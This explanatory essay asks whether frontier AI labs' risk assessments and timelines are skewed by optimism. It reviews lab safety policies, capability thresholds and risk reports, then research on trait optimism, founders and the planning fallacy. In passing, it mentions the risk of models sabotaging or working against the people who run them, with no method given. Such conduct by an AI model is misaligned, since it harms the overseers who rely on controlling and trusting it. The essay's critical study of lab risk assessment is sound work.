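# Are frontier AI labs' risk and timeline judgments biased by optimism?

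## What a frontier lab judges when it assesses risk

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, or models close to them. Four such labs, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews labs' claims about risk. The labs plan for the possibility that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or could work against the people who run it. For the most part, the labs themselves judge how near these dangers are and whether their precautions are adequate.

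In other fields, people who plan and build things have often underestimated cost, time and hazard. It is hard to tell whether frontier labs do the same, partly because a lab makes several different judgments and optimism does not skew them all in the same direction.

### Policies, thresholds and risk reports

Most of the large labs have a safety policy that states in advance which model abilities would worry the company and what it would do if it found them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted twelve developers with such a policy, including xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, though it may also help meet some legal requirements.

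Safety policies centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards or a fuller assessment under the lab's own policy. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains OpenAI's two levels: "High" for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" for abilities that could open new ones. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Google DeepMind (2025) has "critical capability levels", and added a set of earlier "tracked" levels in April 2026.

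Once a model exists, staff test it, consult experts and decide whether it has reached the threshold. A finding that it has not is called a rule-out. In February 2026, Anthropic ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. In the note reporting this, Anthropic (2026) conceded that confident rule-outs were getting harder and needed assessments more subjective than it would like.

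Six months later, after a few days of internal tests on a coming model, Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model met the Critical threshold. Nobody had shown that Astra was that capable, but the uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to tighten security and pause internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. Eleven days later, the company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, citing both Astra and a separate security incident. On September 1, with more evidence, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first time it had placed a model at that level.

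Putting the burden of proof on safety in this way gives some protection against optimism, because doubtful cases are treated as dangerous. But the lab's own staff decide how much doubt is too much, and the lab can rewrite the threshold. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, saying it wanted the threshold to track the danger better. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), worries that the new wording is too narrow. He expects labs to find a way around any threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, but also to treat a plainly dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold when it technically hasn't.

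A risk report is broader than a threshold, which settles a yes-or-no question about one kind of ability. In a risk report, a lab states how likely it thinks its models are to cause catastrophic harm and explains why. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the forerunner of the company's current reports and dealt with misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their makers did not intend. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which accompanies the release of a single model, a risk report covers the company's activities as a whole, including some models that only staff can use, and weighs what the models can do against the safeguards around them. The risk levels are given in words, which in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) ranged from "very low" to "low" with substantial uncertainty.

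### Arrival, readiness and present harm

Three kinds of judgment run through these documents, and it pays to keep them apart:

- **Arrival**: when models will reach a given capability.
- **Readiness**: when the safety work for that capability will be good enough.
- **Present harm**: how likely the models that exist now are to cause serious harm.

In practice, risk assessments can mix findings about the present with forecasts, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research does. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. The word "expect" adds a forecast to what otherwise looks like a finding about the present. The forecast is also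 demanding, because doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain, then a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic has already found it hard to judge when a model will reach a dangerous level. Its first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", or room for a model to grow before reaching that level. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. It had used rough predictions instead.

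Anthropic covers readiness in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments. In April 2026 the company announced that it had met two of them by launching a set of "moonshot" security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. This is a good sign, but starting projects and writing reports are among the easiest goals to meet on time, and meeting them is poor evidence of when Anthropic will be secure against the best-resourced attackers.

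Risk reports cover present harm, and Anthropic keeps to that scope fairly strictly. Mowshowitz points out that the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report covers only existing models, and he would have liked projections as well. This matters for assessing optimism because a lab could correctly judge that its present models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still be wrong about whether its safeguards will be ready for the next ones.

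### Bias and calibration

Systematic bias is error that tends to fall on the same side of the truth across many judgments, whereas random error falls on both sides.

Suppose five safety projects each take ten months. One team guessed 7, 13, 9, 11 and 10 months. Its guesses miss by as much as three months, but they average ten, so the team shows no systematic bias. Another team guessed 6, 7, 8, 6 and 8 months. Those guesses average seven, and every one is too short. Both teams guessed seven months once, so nobody could use that guess alone to tell which team is biased. For the same reason, one missed deadline, or one model that turned out more dangerous than expected, is weak evidence of bias.

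Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to each of a hundred mishaps, about ten should occur. If 25 occur, the forecaster understated the risk.

Checking a lab's risk estimates against what happens hardly works for catastrophes. Suppose a lab puts the yearly chance of one at 1 percent when the real figure is 5 percent. At 1 percent, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. At 5 percent, it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence, and it would favour the lab's wrong figure over the true one by odds of about 3 to 2. Any useful test of lab judgment has to use things that resolve sooner and more often, such as deadlines, forecasts and smaller incidents.

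A rating of "very low" cannot be scored until someone attaches a number to it. Cotra (2026) argues more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that the field has no settled way of measuring the risk.

### The argument

The case for thinking that labs are too optimistic has four premises.

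1. People who build a technology tend to judge it more favourably than outcomes warrant.
2. They estimate from their own plans and neglect comparable cases.
3. Such people make the labs' judgments, and make them in that way.
4. Existing checks do not remove the error.

**Conclusion:** Lab assessments understate risk and the time that safety work needs.

The premises about builders and their plans are claims about people in general, and most of the evidence for them comes from outside AI. The premise about who makes lab judgments is partly documented. At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, make the final decision. The people who judge the risks therefore belong to the company that builds the AI. This doesn't show whether they also take what psychologists call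 the inside view, which means estimating from the details of their own case, and ignore comparable cases.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. Anthropic's policy does not require the company to change its rating when a reviewer disagrees. It requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board, asks for a review. The trust gained that power in April 2026 and, according to Mowshowitz, did not use it for the August report.

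In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It treats a full safety case, the kind of comprehensive, evidence-based argument used in other safety-critical industries, as something to build towards.

The published work closest to this argument is *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They read five labs' policies as of early 2025 and found that several labs treated test results as an upper limit on what a model can do. A test only gives a lower limit, because later users may find ways to get more out of the model. They also found that all five labs wrote about safeguards as if they were much stronger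 than they are, failed to allow properly for dangerous abilities that the tests miss, and had no process for assigning probabilities.

These criticisms are serious, and the point about floors and ceilings seems plainly right, but they are not quite evidence of bias. Collman and colleagues examined how labs wrote their policies and did not compare the labs' estimates with later outcomes. They also think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence with today's understanding, and a reader who disagrees will see less overconfidence in the same documents. Finally, they attribute a good part of the problem to incentives, because they suspect an honest total would scare off investors and alarm policymakers. If they are right, the problem is strategic misrepresentation, which means knowingly giving a favourable estimate to win approval or money, and teaching people to estimate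 better would not fix it.

The argument has two more possible weak points. First, even if every premise holds, it establishes only the direction of the bias, not its size, and the error could be too small to matter, as when a lab puts a one-in-a-million risk at one in two million. Second, the meaning of "favourably" is clear when someone is judging a bridge, but with a frontier model it depends on what the builder is judging favourably.

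### Which way optimism pushes

A lab can overrate how capable its models are or how well its safety work (the filters that block misuse, the monitoring, and the training meant to make a model behave well) prevents harm. If it overrates its models, it will expect dangerous capabilities too soon and may think today's models could cause harms that they can't, so its boosterism will look the same as alarm. Overrating its safety work will lead it to underestimate the harm.

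| Judgment | Error if the lab overrates its models | Error if the lab overrates its safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival: when capabilities will come | Date too early | Little direct effect |
| Readiness: when safety work will be done | Date too early, if the lab counts on its models to do the work | Date too early |
| Present harm: how likely it is now | Too high | Too low |

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it expects models to do most security work soon, which makes the entry for models and readiness less hypothetical. A lab that overrates its models could therefore be too worried about the danger they pose and also complacent about the defence against it.

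There is no reason to expect the two errors in the bottom row to cancel out. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1 percent chance of attempting something that would cause a catastrophe, and that safeguards would stop 90 percent of such attempts. The remaining risk is 0.01 × 0.10, or one in 1,000. If the lab is too optimistic about both the model and the safeguards, it might put these figures at 2 percent and 99 percent. Its estimate of the remaining risk would then be 0.02 × 0.01, or one in 5,000, which is a fifth of the actual risk. The lab doubles the chance of an attempt, but by overrating the safeguards only slightly, it cuts the share of attempts that get through tenfold, from 10 percent to 1 percent.

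Optimism about dates can leave a lab with either more or less time to spare than it expected. A lab might expect a dangerous capability in 12 months and the safeguards for it in 9, leaving three months to spare. If both take twice as long, the capability arrives at 24 months and the safeguards at 18, so the lab has six months to spare even though both forecasts were badly optimistic. If the capability arrives on schedule and only the safeguards take twice as long, the lab spends six months with a dangerous model and no adequate protection. So evidence that lab staff expect everything too early would not, by itself, show that they are running more risk than they think.

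## Optimism as a trait and optimism as an error

The case against the labs starts from the claim that people who build a technology tend to judge it too favourably. Psychologists use "optimism" to mean either a temperament, the habit of expecting things to go well, or an error, expecting them to go better than the evidence supports. An optimistic temperament among lab staff would be worrying only if it led to the error, and the evidence that it does is less consistent than one might expect.

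### The Life Orientation Test

Researchers usually measure the temperament, which they call dispositional optimism, with the Life Orientation Test, a questionnaire that Michael Scheier, Charles Carver and a colleague revised in 1994. People rate their agreement with ten statements from 0 to 4. *Optimism and mental imagery*, a study that used the test, describes the scoring. Three statements are hopeful, such as "I'm always optimistic about my future", three are gloomy, such as "I hardly ever expect things to go my way", and four are filler. Researchers reverse the answers to the gloomy statements, so a 1 counts as a 3, and add them to the answers to the hopeful ones for a total between 0 and 24.

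Optimism scores are fairly stable over time. When four groups of students retook the test after 4, 12, 24 and 28 months, their old and new scores correlated at 0.68, 0.60, 0.56 and 0.79 respectively, according to *Loneliness and Optimism among Polish Nursing Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Psychologists still disagree about whether optimism and pessimism are two ends of one scale or two separate traits, as *The Role of Optimism and Psychosocial Factors in Athletes Recovery* notes. They might be separate because a person can expect many good things and many bad things at the same time.

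People who score high on trait optimism tend to be healthier. *Unrealistic Optimism in the Time of Coronavirus Pandemic* lists studies in which optimists had high blood pressure less often than pessimists and recovered faster from coronary bypass surgery. Scheier and Carver think that optimists take better care of themselves and that hopeful expectations reduce the body's response to stress. Good health may also make people optimistic, since people in decent health have good reason to expect to stay that way.

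Either way, a high score is not in itself an error. If optimists recover faster, an optimist who expects a quick recovery is right. The questionnaire also includes no particular event or probability, so its answers can't be checked against an outcome. *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, 2019) points out that an upbeat outlook is rational for some people. A healthy woman with savings and a secure job might score 20 and be correct, while the owner of a failing shop might score 12 and still be too hopeful.

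### Unrealistic optimism and its critics

To find an error in people's expectations, researchers need something to compare them with. Nobody knows a given student's true chance of developing a stomach ulcer, so in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how much their own chances of 42 events differed from their classmates' chances. On the whole, they rated their chances as above average for good events and below average for bad ones. They can't all have been right, because accurate differences from the average would cancel out.

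Many later studies used a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). This method assumes that if people are unbiased, their answers should average zero.

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note*, showed that this doesn't follow. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate the problem with lung cancer, which about 6 percent of people in the UK develop. Imagine that everyone knows their own future perfectly. The 6 percent who will get the disease circle +3. The other 94 percent know that they are safe, and modestly circle −1. The average answer is

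0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76.

A researcher would report optimism even in a group of people who know exactly what will happen to them. Their answers would average zero only if the unlucky 6 percent answered nearly 16 times as far from zero as everyone else, but the scale stops at 3.

Small samples add to the trouble. In a class of 25, the expected number of future cases is 1.5, and there is about a 55 percent chance of getting one or none. So a typical study has slightly too few unlucky people in it. (The studies with too many miss by more, so this affects how many studies seem to find optimism rather than the average across all of them.)

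Wrong beliefs about how common an event is can make people look optimistic even when they overestimate their own risk. People's guesses about rare events tend to be too high, because a guess near zero has more room to err upward than downward. Suppose a disease strikes 10 percent of people, but everyone thinks it strikes 20 percent. Everyone takes a test that is positive for 80 percent of those who will get the disease and 20 percent of those who won't, so 26 percent of people test positive. If everyone then applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, those who test positive put their own risk at 50 percent and the rest put theirs at about 6 percent. The average is about 17 percent. This is below the 20 percent they assign to the average person, so the standard comparative method would count them as optimists, although their average estimate is well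 above the true figure of 10 percent.

Rare good events can help distinguish optimism bias from a statistical artifact. Wishful thinkers should rate themselves more likely than others to experience such events, while unbiased people will look pessimistic because most of them will never experience the events and have some sense of this. Weinstein's good events included owning a home and living past eighty, which are common enough that both explanations predict the same result. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for the statistical problems and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

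That seriously weakens the comparative studies, which supply most of the evidence for unrealistic optimism, but it doesn't prove that people are realistic. Other psychologists suspect that people think hard about their own chances and hardly at all about anyone else's. That would be an error, but it would make people too pessimistic about rare good events just as readily as it made them too optimistic about rare bad ones.

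### Good news and bad news

*Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) describes a different approach, which Tali Sharot and colleagues tried in 2011. Participants estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, learn how common each one is among people like them, and estimate again. For someone who guessed 40 percent, a true rate of 30 percent is good news and 50 percent is bad news. An unbiased learner would revise their estimate about as much in both cases, but Sharot's participants revised theirs more after good news. If people generally learn this way, their optimism could survive much contrary evidence.

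Shah, Harris and colleagues objected in 2016 that this, too, could be an artefact. When they used good events instead of misfortunes, the pattern reversed, and people changed their estimates more after bad news. Real optimism should make people respond more to good news for both kinds of event.

Garrett and Sharot agree that the flip was an artefact, but attribute it to Shah's choice of events, most of which were uncommon. Suppose an event has a rate of 20 percent, people's first guesses are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone then moves halfway to the truth. Those who guessed too high start 40 points away on average and move 20, while those who guessed too low start 10 points away and move 5. The larger move is a response to good news if the event is a misfortune, which makes the group look optimistic, and to bad news if the event is pleasant, which makes the group look pessimistic.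 Garrett and Sharot simulated 1,000 experiments with each of Shah's lists of events, and every one produced a spurious bias. When the event rates were centred on 50 percent, only about 5 percent of experiments did, as expected by chance.

They then ran the experiment on 142 people, using 54 everyday events whose rates centred on 50 percent. For bad events, people moved their estimates by 10.66 points after good news and 6.62 after bad news. For good events, the figures were 8.71 and 7.79.

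Shah's team also argued that rational people with reason to think themselves safer than average would update unevenly after good and bad news. Garrett and Sharot reply that in their earlier data from 32 people, participants' private evidence did not, on average, suggest that their risk was higher or lower than average, and that they still departed further from Bayes' theorem after bad news than after good.

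The asymmetry is probably real, at least in this task, but it was less than a point for good events. The researchers also excluded 56 of their 200 recruits for signs of depression, which earlier work had linked to an absence of the bias, so the result may not hold for people in general. The asymmetry also seems to affect mainly beliefs about oneself. *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014) found that when people revised their beliefs about how common a risk is in the population, their prior beliefs could account for the asymmetry. A lab estimating the danger from its own model is judging neither its staff's personal prospects nor a population rate, and it is hard to say which the task resembles more.

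### People who start ventures

Founders resemble the people who run AI labs more than students do. In 1985, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, typically about a year earlier. *Entrepreneurs’ Perceived Chances for Success* (1988) reports the odds of success the owners gave their own business and "any business like yours", on a scale from 0 to 10 chances in 10.

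| | Own business | Similar businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds of success | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| Gave odds of 7 in 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| Gave odds of 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |

Only 5 percent rated their own chances below those of similar firms. Earlier studies had found that 50 to 71 percent of businesses closed or changed hands within five years.

The lung cancer problem hardly applies here, because success in business isn't rare in the way that lung cancer is. But the survey didn't define success, and an owner who sells at a profit counts as a failure in some of the survival figures. Everyone in the sample had also joined a business federation, and most had lasted several months, so they may really have had better prospects than most founders. It is harder to excuse that badly prepared founders were as confident as well-prepared ones. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine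 things that earlier research had tied to success, including education, starting capital and number of partners, and together these explained about 1 percent of the variation in the odds founders gave themselves.

*Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014) also cites a finding that American entrepreneurs overestimate the chance of reaching at least $10 million in sales more than fivefold. Fewer than 1 percent of firms founded in 1996 had passed that level six years later. Some of this overestimate may come from a general tendency to overestimate the chance of rare events, which would apply to rare disasters as well.

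Inventors are a stricter test because some of them get expert advice and ignore it. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007) studied 820 Canadian inventors who had paid an evaluation centre to assess their ideas. They report in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* that 29 percent of those advised to stop kept spending money and 51 percent kept spending time. The extra effort produced little or nothing of value. The optimists among them spent 166 percent more than the pessimists. Sunk costs also mattered, since those who had already spent $10,000 went on to spend about another $10,000. The inventors overrated their performance on a general knowledge test more than a comparison group of 300 Canadians did, but this had no effect on whether they carried on. Adomdza adds in *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?* that an illusion of control, an exaggerated belief that one can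 influence events, also kept them going.

However, an inventor who persists may have judged the odds correctly. Åstebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, followed 1,091 inventions, of which only 7 to 9 percent reached the market. Most of the 75 that did lost money, but six returned more than 1,400 percent. An inventor could know these odds and still want to take the gamble, much as people buy lottery tickets knowing they will probably lose.

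### Who takes the job, and what the job does to them

If founders are too optimistic, it could be because optimists choose to found companies or because founding a company makes people optimistic. Cooper's survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it polled founders after they had committed to their companies. Cooper and colleagues favour the second. People tend to exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it, and researchers have seen this in voters, job seekers and people betting on horses.

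Dawson and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring optimism while people were still employees. In a large British survey, people said each year whether they expected to be better or worse off financially in a year's time, and a year later they said whether they were. The researchers averaged the gap between the two answers over several years to measure optimism as an error. They compared 618 employees who later started businesses with 7,367 who never did.

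Future founders were already more optimistic than lifelong employees, so optimistic people do select into founding businesses. An extra standard deviation of optimism raised the chance of going into business by about a fifth. But the two groups differed on average by only an eighth of a standard deviation. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen future founder would be more optimistic than a randomly chosen lifelong employee only about 54% of the time.

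Among the self-employed, each extra standard deviation of optimism was associated with earning about £283 less a month, or a fifth of average self-employed earnings, after the researchers controlled for what people had earned as employees. They attribute this to optimists overrating self-employment and so leaving decent jobs for weak projects that a realist would turn down. A taste for independence wouldn't explain why optimistic founders earn less than other founders, though many founders do accept lower pay to be their own boss.

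Self-employment also seems to make people more optimistic. Dawson and colleagues cite earlier research in which optimism came before self-employment and then grew with it. *Financial Optimism and Entrepreneurial Satisfaction* (2017) suggests this is because optimism tends to be strongest when the outcome is uncertain and people feel they control it, as they do when running a business.

Selection can bias a group even if nobody in it has an optimistic temperament. Suppose a venture has a 50 percent chance of working, and equal numbers of engineers put the chance at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent. Their guesses average 50 percent, so the group is unbiased. If only those who guessed 60 or more join, the average inside the venture will be 65 percent. All of them estimated honestly, and a personality questionnaire such as the Life Orientation Test would not detect the bias.

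### Whether optimism pays

Founders may need some optimism. The median owner in Cooper and colleagues' study worked 60 hours a week or more, and they suggest that confidence helps people keep up that effort and find ways around setbacks, which could improve their actual chances. Some psychologists go further and hold that ordinary functioning depends on small, systematic illusions, a view that *Optimism, Agency, and Success* discusses.

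There is much better evidence that optimism helps people persist than that persisting benefits them. The inventors who persisted against advice gained almost nothing from it. In Dawson's study, optimistic employees earned slightly more than other employees, but the researchers attributed this to luck, because someone who has a bad year looks like an optimist in the data and their earnings then tend to recover. A better argument for optimism is that inventing pays collectively. Åstebro calculated that buying a stake in all 1,091 inventions would have returned 11.4 percent, which is more than a safe investment but less than venture capital usually earns. A society might do quite well out of people who overrate their own ideas, as long as those people bear most of the losses when they fail, but this argument doesn't apply to a company whose failures could hurt everyone else.

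Some kinds of overconfidence appear to hinder innovation. Åstebro and colleagues describe an experiment in which students and managers ran a virtual ice cream stand and could either tweak a given strategy or try new ones. The experimenters also measured overprecision, or being too sure that one's estimates are accurate, by asking participants trivia questions and having them give ranges they were 90 percent certain contained the answers. Those whose ranges were too narrow experimented less and made less money.

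### From temperament to probabilities

If everyone at a frontier lab scored high on the Life Orientation Test, what could we infer about the lab's probability estimates?

The most direct evidence comes from a laboratory task in which people learned how often abstract shapes led to a reward. *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward* reports that people who scored high on the optimism test overestimated the chance of a reward when they had little information. The bias disappeared as they became less uncertain, and it didn't extend to losses. If lab staff see a catastrophe as a loss, this suggests that a lab of optimists would overrate its chances of good outcomes, mostly where data are scarce, but would judge the chance of disaster about as well as anyone else. However, someone who has spent two years building safeguards may well see a 1 percent chance of catastrophe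 as a 99 percent chance that the safeguards hold, and think of that as the chance of a reward. The task can't show which way lab staff see it.

Being more optimistic than other people also doesn't mean being more wrong. Åstebro and colleagues cite a study of monthly Swedish surveys in which entrepreneurs were more optimistic than other people about the national economy and also made smaller forecasting errors. This can happen when other people are too pessimistic. If the true chance of growth is 50 percent, an entrepreneur who says 55 is more optimistic than a neighbour who says 30, but much closer to the truth.

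Trait research also deals with individuals, while a lab's risk rating comes out of tests, drafts and arguments among colleagues. Pooling opinions cancels out random errors but not a bias that all the assessors share. If a lab employs both worriers and enthusiasts, their biases may partly cancel, to a degree that depends on whose opinions count when the lab settles on a rating. Surveys of AI developers can show whether they are more hopeful than other people, but finding out whether they are too hopeful requires comparing their forecasts with outcomes.

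## The planning fallacy and the neglect of comparable cases

Working from a plan is often enough to make people's estimates optimistic, whatever their temperament, because a plan lists the steps that will get the job done and leaves out problems like illness, late deliveries and colleagues quitting. If lab staff estimate this way, hiring more pessimistic people might not help much.

### The inside and outside views

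The idea goes back to *Intuitive Prediction*, a report that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) wrote for the US military and published more widely in 1979. They distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as a novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. A forecaster who works from the details of the case takes the inside view, and one who starts from the outcomes of similar cases takes the outside view.

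The planning fallacy is underestimating the time or cost of one's own task despite knowing that similar tasks overran. Kahneman and Tversky attributed it to the inside view, which means focusing on the details of the task rather than on how similar tasks turned out. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) explains that Dan Lovallo and Kahneman broadened the term in 2003 to include underestimating risks and overestimating benefits. The narrower meaning is safer here because the best-known experiments measured time.

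Kahneman and Tversky also explained why the inside view tends to be too optimistic. A building opens on schedule only if there are no strikes, late materials or freak weather. Suppose there are ten such hazards, each with an independent 5 percent chance of causing a delay. The chance of avoiding them all is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A planner could correctly judge each hazard unlikely and still finish late about four times in ten. Planners add some slack, but Kahneman and Tversky thought it was rarely enough, because people adjust too little from the completion date they first estimated.

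Kahneman saw this himself while helping to write a curriculum for a new high school subject in Israel. In Flyvbjerg's retelling, each team member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall similar teams at the same stage. He said that about 40 percent of them had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

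One anecdote proves little, and the expert was relying on his memory. But his written guess was in the same range as everyone else's, even though he already knew how the other teams had fared, because he hadn't thought to use that knowledge until somebody asked.

### Students predicting their own work

In the best-known experiments on the planning fallacy, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, 1994) asked Canadian psychology students when they would finish various tasks, then checked when they actually finished.

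| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Schoolwork planned for the week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Chores and other personal tasks | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School project, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| One-hour computer exercise | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

For most of these tasks, the average delay is probably too low, because it leaves out students who hadn't finished when the researchers stopped checking.

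The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if "everything went as poorly as it possibly could". These worst-case estimates averaged 48.6 days, a week less than the students actually took on average, and only about half of the students finished within their own estimate. Still, students who expected to take longer generally did (predicted and actual times correlated at 0.77), so the predictions were a much better guide to which students would take longer than to how long each would take.

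Buehler and colleagues told some of the students that the study was about the accuracy of predictions, and those students were as optimistic as the rest, so they weren't just trying to look good. They also seem to have believed their forecasts. On schoolwork they were, on average, 74 percent certain of finishing on time, but only 37 percent of the work was finished on time. Strategic misrepresentation can explain some low bids for bridges and tunnels, but it doesn't fit this case because the students weren't competing for a contract.

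The researchers recorded students talking aloud as they made a prediction. On average, 71 percent of a student's thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3 percent were about what might go wrong, 6 percent were about past successes and 1 percent were about past problems. When asked afterwards about a time they had been late, students gave more temporary and more specific causes than they gave for a friend's lateness. Explaining every delay as a one-off can keep people from concluding, even after years, that they are usually late.

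Reminding students when they had finished past work didn't make their predictions much more accurate. Before predicting when they would finish the computer exercise, one group described when they normally finished such work, which was about a day before the deadline. They predicted 5.3 days on average and took 6.3. Another group also had to work out what date their habits implied for this exercise and describe a plausible way they could end up finishing then. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0.

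The extra step removed the bias on average because some students now guessed too late, which offset the guesses that were still too early. The typical prediction still missed by 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 among students who got no prompting. Buehler and colleagues also concede that the step may have worked simply by making students imagine a more pessimistic scenario, in which case the record itself had little effect.

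In the last experiment, other students predicted when the unprompted group would finish. Nearly half of these observers mentioned the person's past record, compared with only 2 percent of the people doing the exercise. The observers guessed 8.5 days, which was 1.7 days too late, while the people doing the exercise had guessed 1.3 days too early. Using the record made the observers less optimistic but no more accurate.

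### What counts as neglect

Reference-class neglect means making an estimate without using the available outcomes of comparable cases. If there are no comparable cases, or nobody could have learned how they turned out, the forecaster hasn't neglected anything.

The planning fallacy overlaps with base-rate neglect, which is giving too little weight to a known frequency. In a typical experiment on base rates, researchers give participants the relevant figure and the participants barely use it. Planners aren't given a figure, so they have to decide which past projects are comparable and find out what happened to them, and often they never start. The curriculum team made its first guesses without looking for a record of similar projects. When the expert supplied one, the team ignored it, which is also base-rate neglect.

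Overconfidence, meaning giving ranges that are too narrow, is a different fault from ignoring comparable cases. In studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, the right answer typically fell outside people's 98 percent ranges more than 25 percent of the time. A planner who says "somewhere between one year and fifteen" may have ignored every past project and still not be overconfident, because the range is so wide.

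Neglecting comparable cases also differs from optimism because it can push an estimate either way. Suppose a town approves nine out of ten loft conversions within three months. A homeowner who never looks this up and worries about the neighbours' objections might expect to wait a year. The homeowner is taking the inside view, just as the curriculum team did. The inside view usually produces optimism because people base their estimates on plans, and plans describe how things will succeed. Someone who estimates a danger by imagining disasters may overestimate it. A lab's staff could err in either direction, depending on whether they start from the design of their safeguards or from a vivid account of how those safeguards fail.

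### Forgetting the competition

The other firms in a market are a comparison group that a would-be entrant can forget. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested this with a laboratory game. Players had $10 each and learned how many successful firms the market could hold, which was two, four, six or eight. They then decided, all at once, whether to enter. Anyone who stayed out kept the $10. The top-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every entrant ranked below them lost $10. When the market was full, the entrants' combined profit was therefore

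$50 − $10 × (entrants − capacity).

With a capacity of four, nine entrants made nothing between them and a tenth put the industry $10 in the red.

In 12 rounds the ranking was random, and in another 12 it depended on puzzles or on a quiz about sports and current events. Nobody learned their rank until the end. More players entered when skill decided the ranking, so industry profits were lower in those rounds. The gap was widest in sessions whose invitations had said that skill would affect earnings. Players in those sessions should have expected the other volunteers to think they were good at quizzes too. Camerer and Lovallo called the failure to account for this reference group neglect.

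Players also earned a dollar each time they correctly forecast the number of entrants. Camerer and Lovallo concluded from these forecasts that players expected many rivals and thought they would beat them, so underestimating the number of rivals wasn't the main problem.

The result has not held up well. Six of the eight original sessions had only male players, so *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women. It found only very weak evidence that skill-based ranking lowered profits, and players who had volunteered for a game of skill entered less often than other players. The women among these volunteers did worse on the sports quiz than the men, so it was sensible that they also entered less often. In a second experiment, which ranked people by how well they added numbers, skill made no difference to entry.

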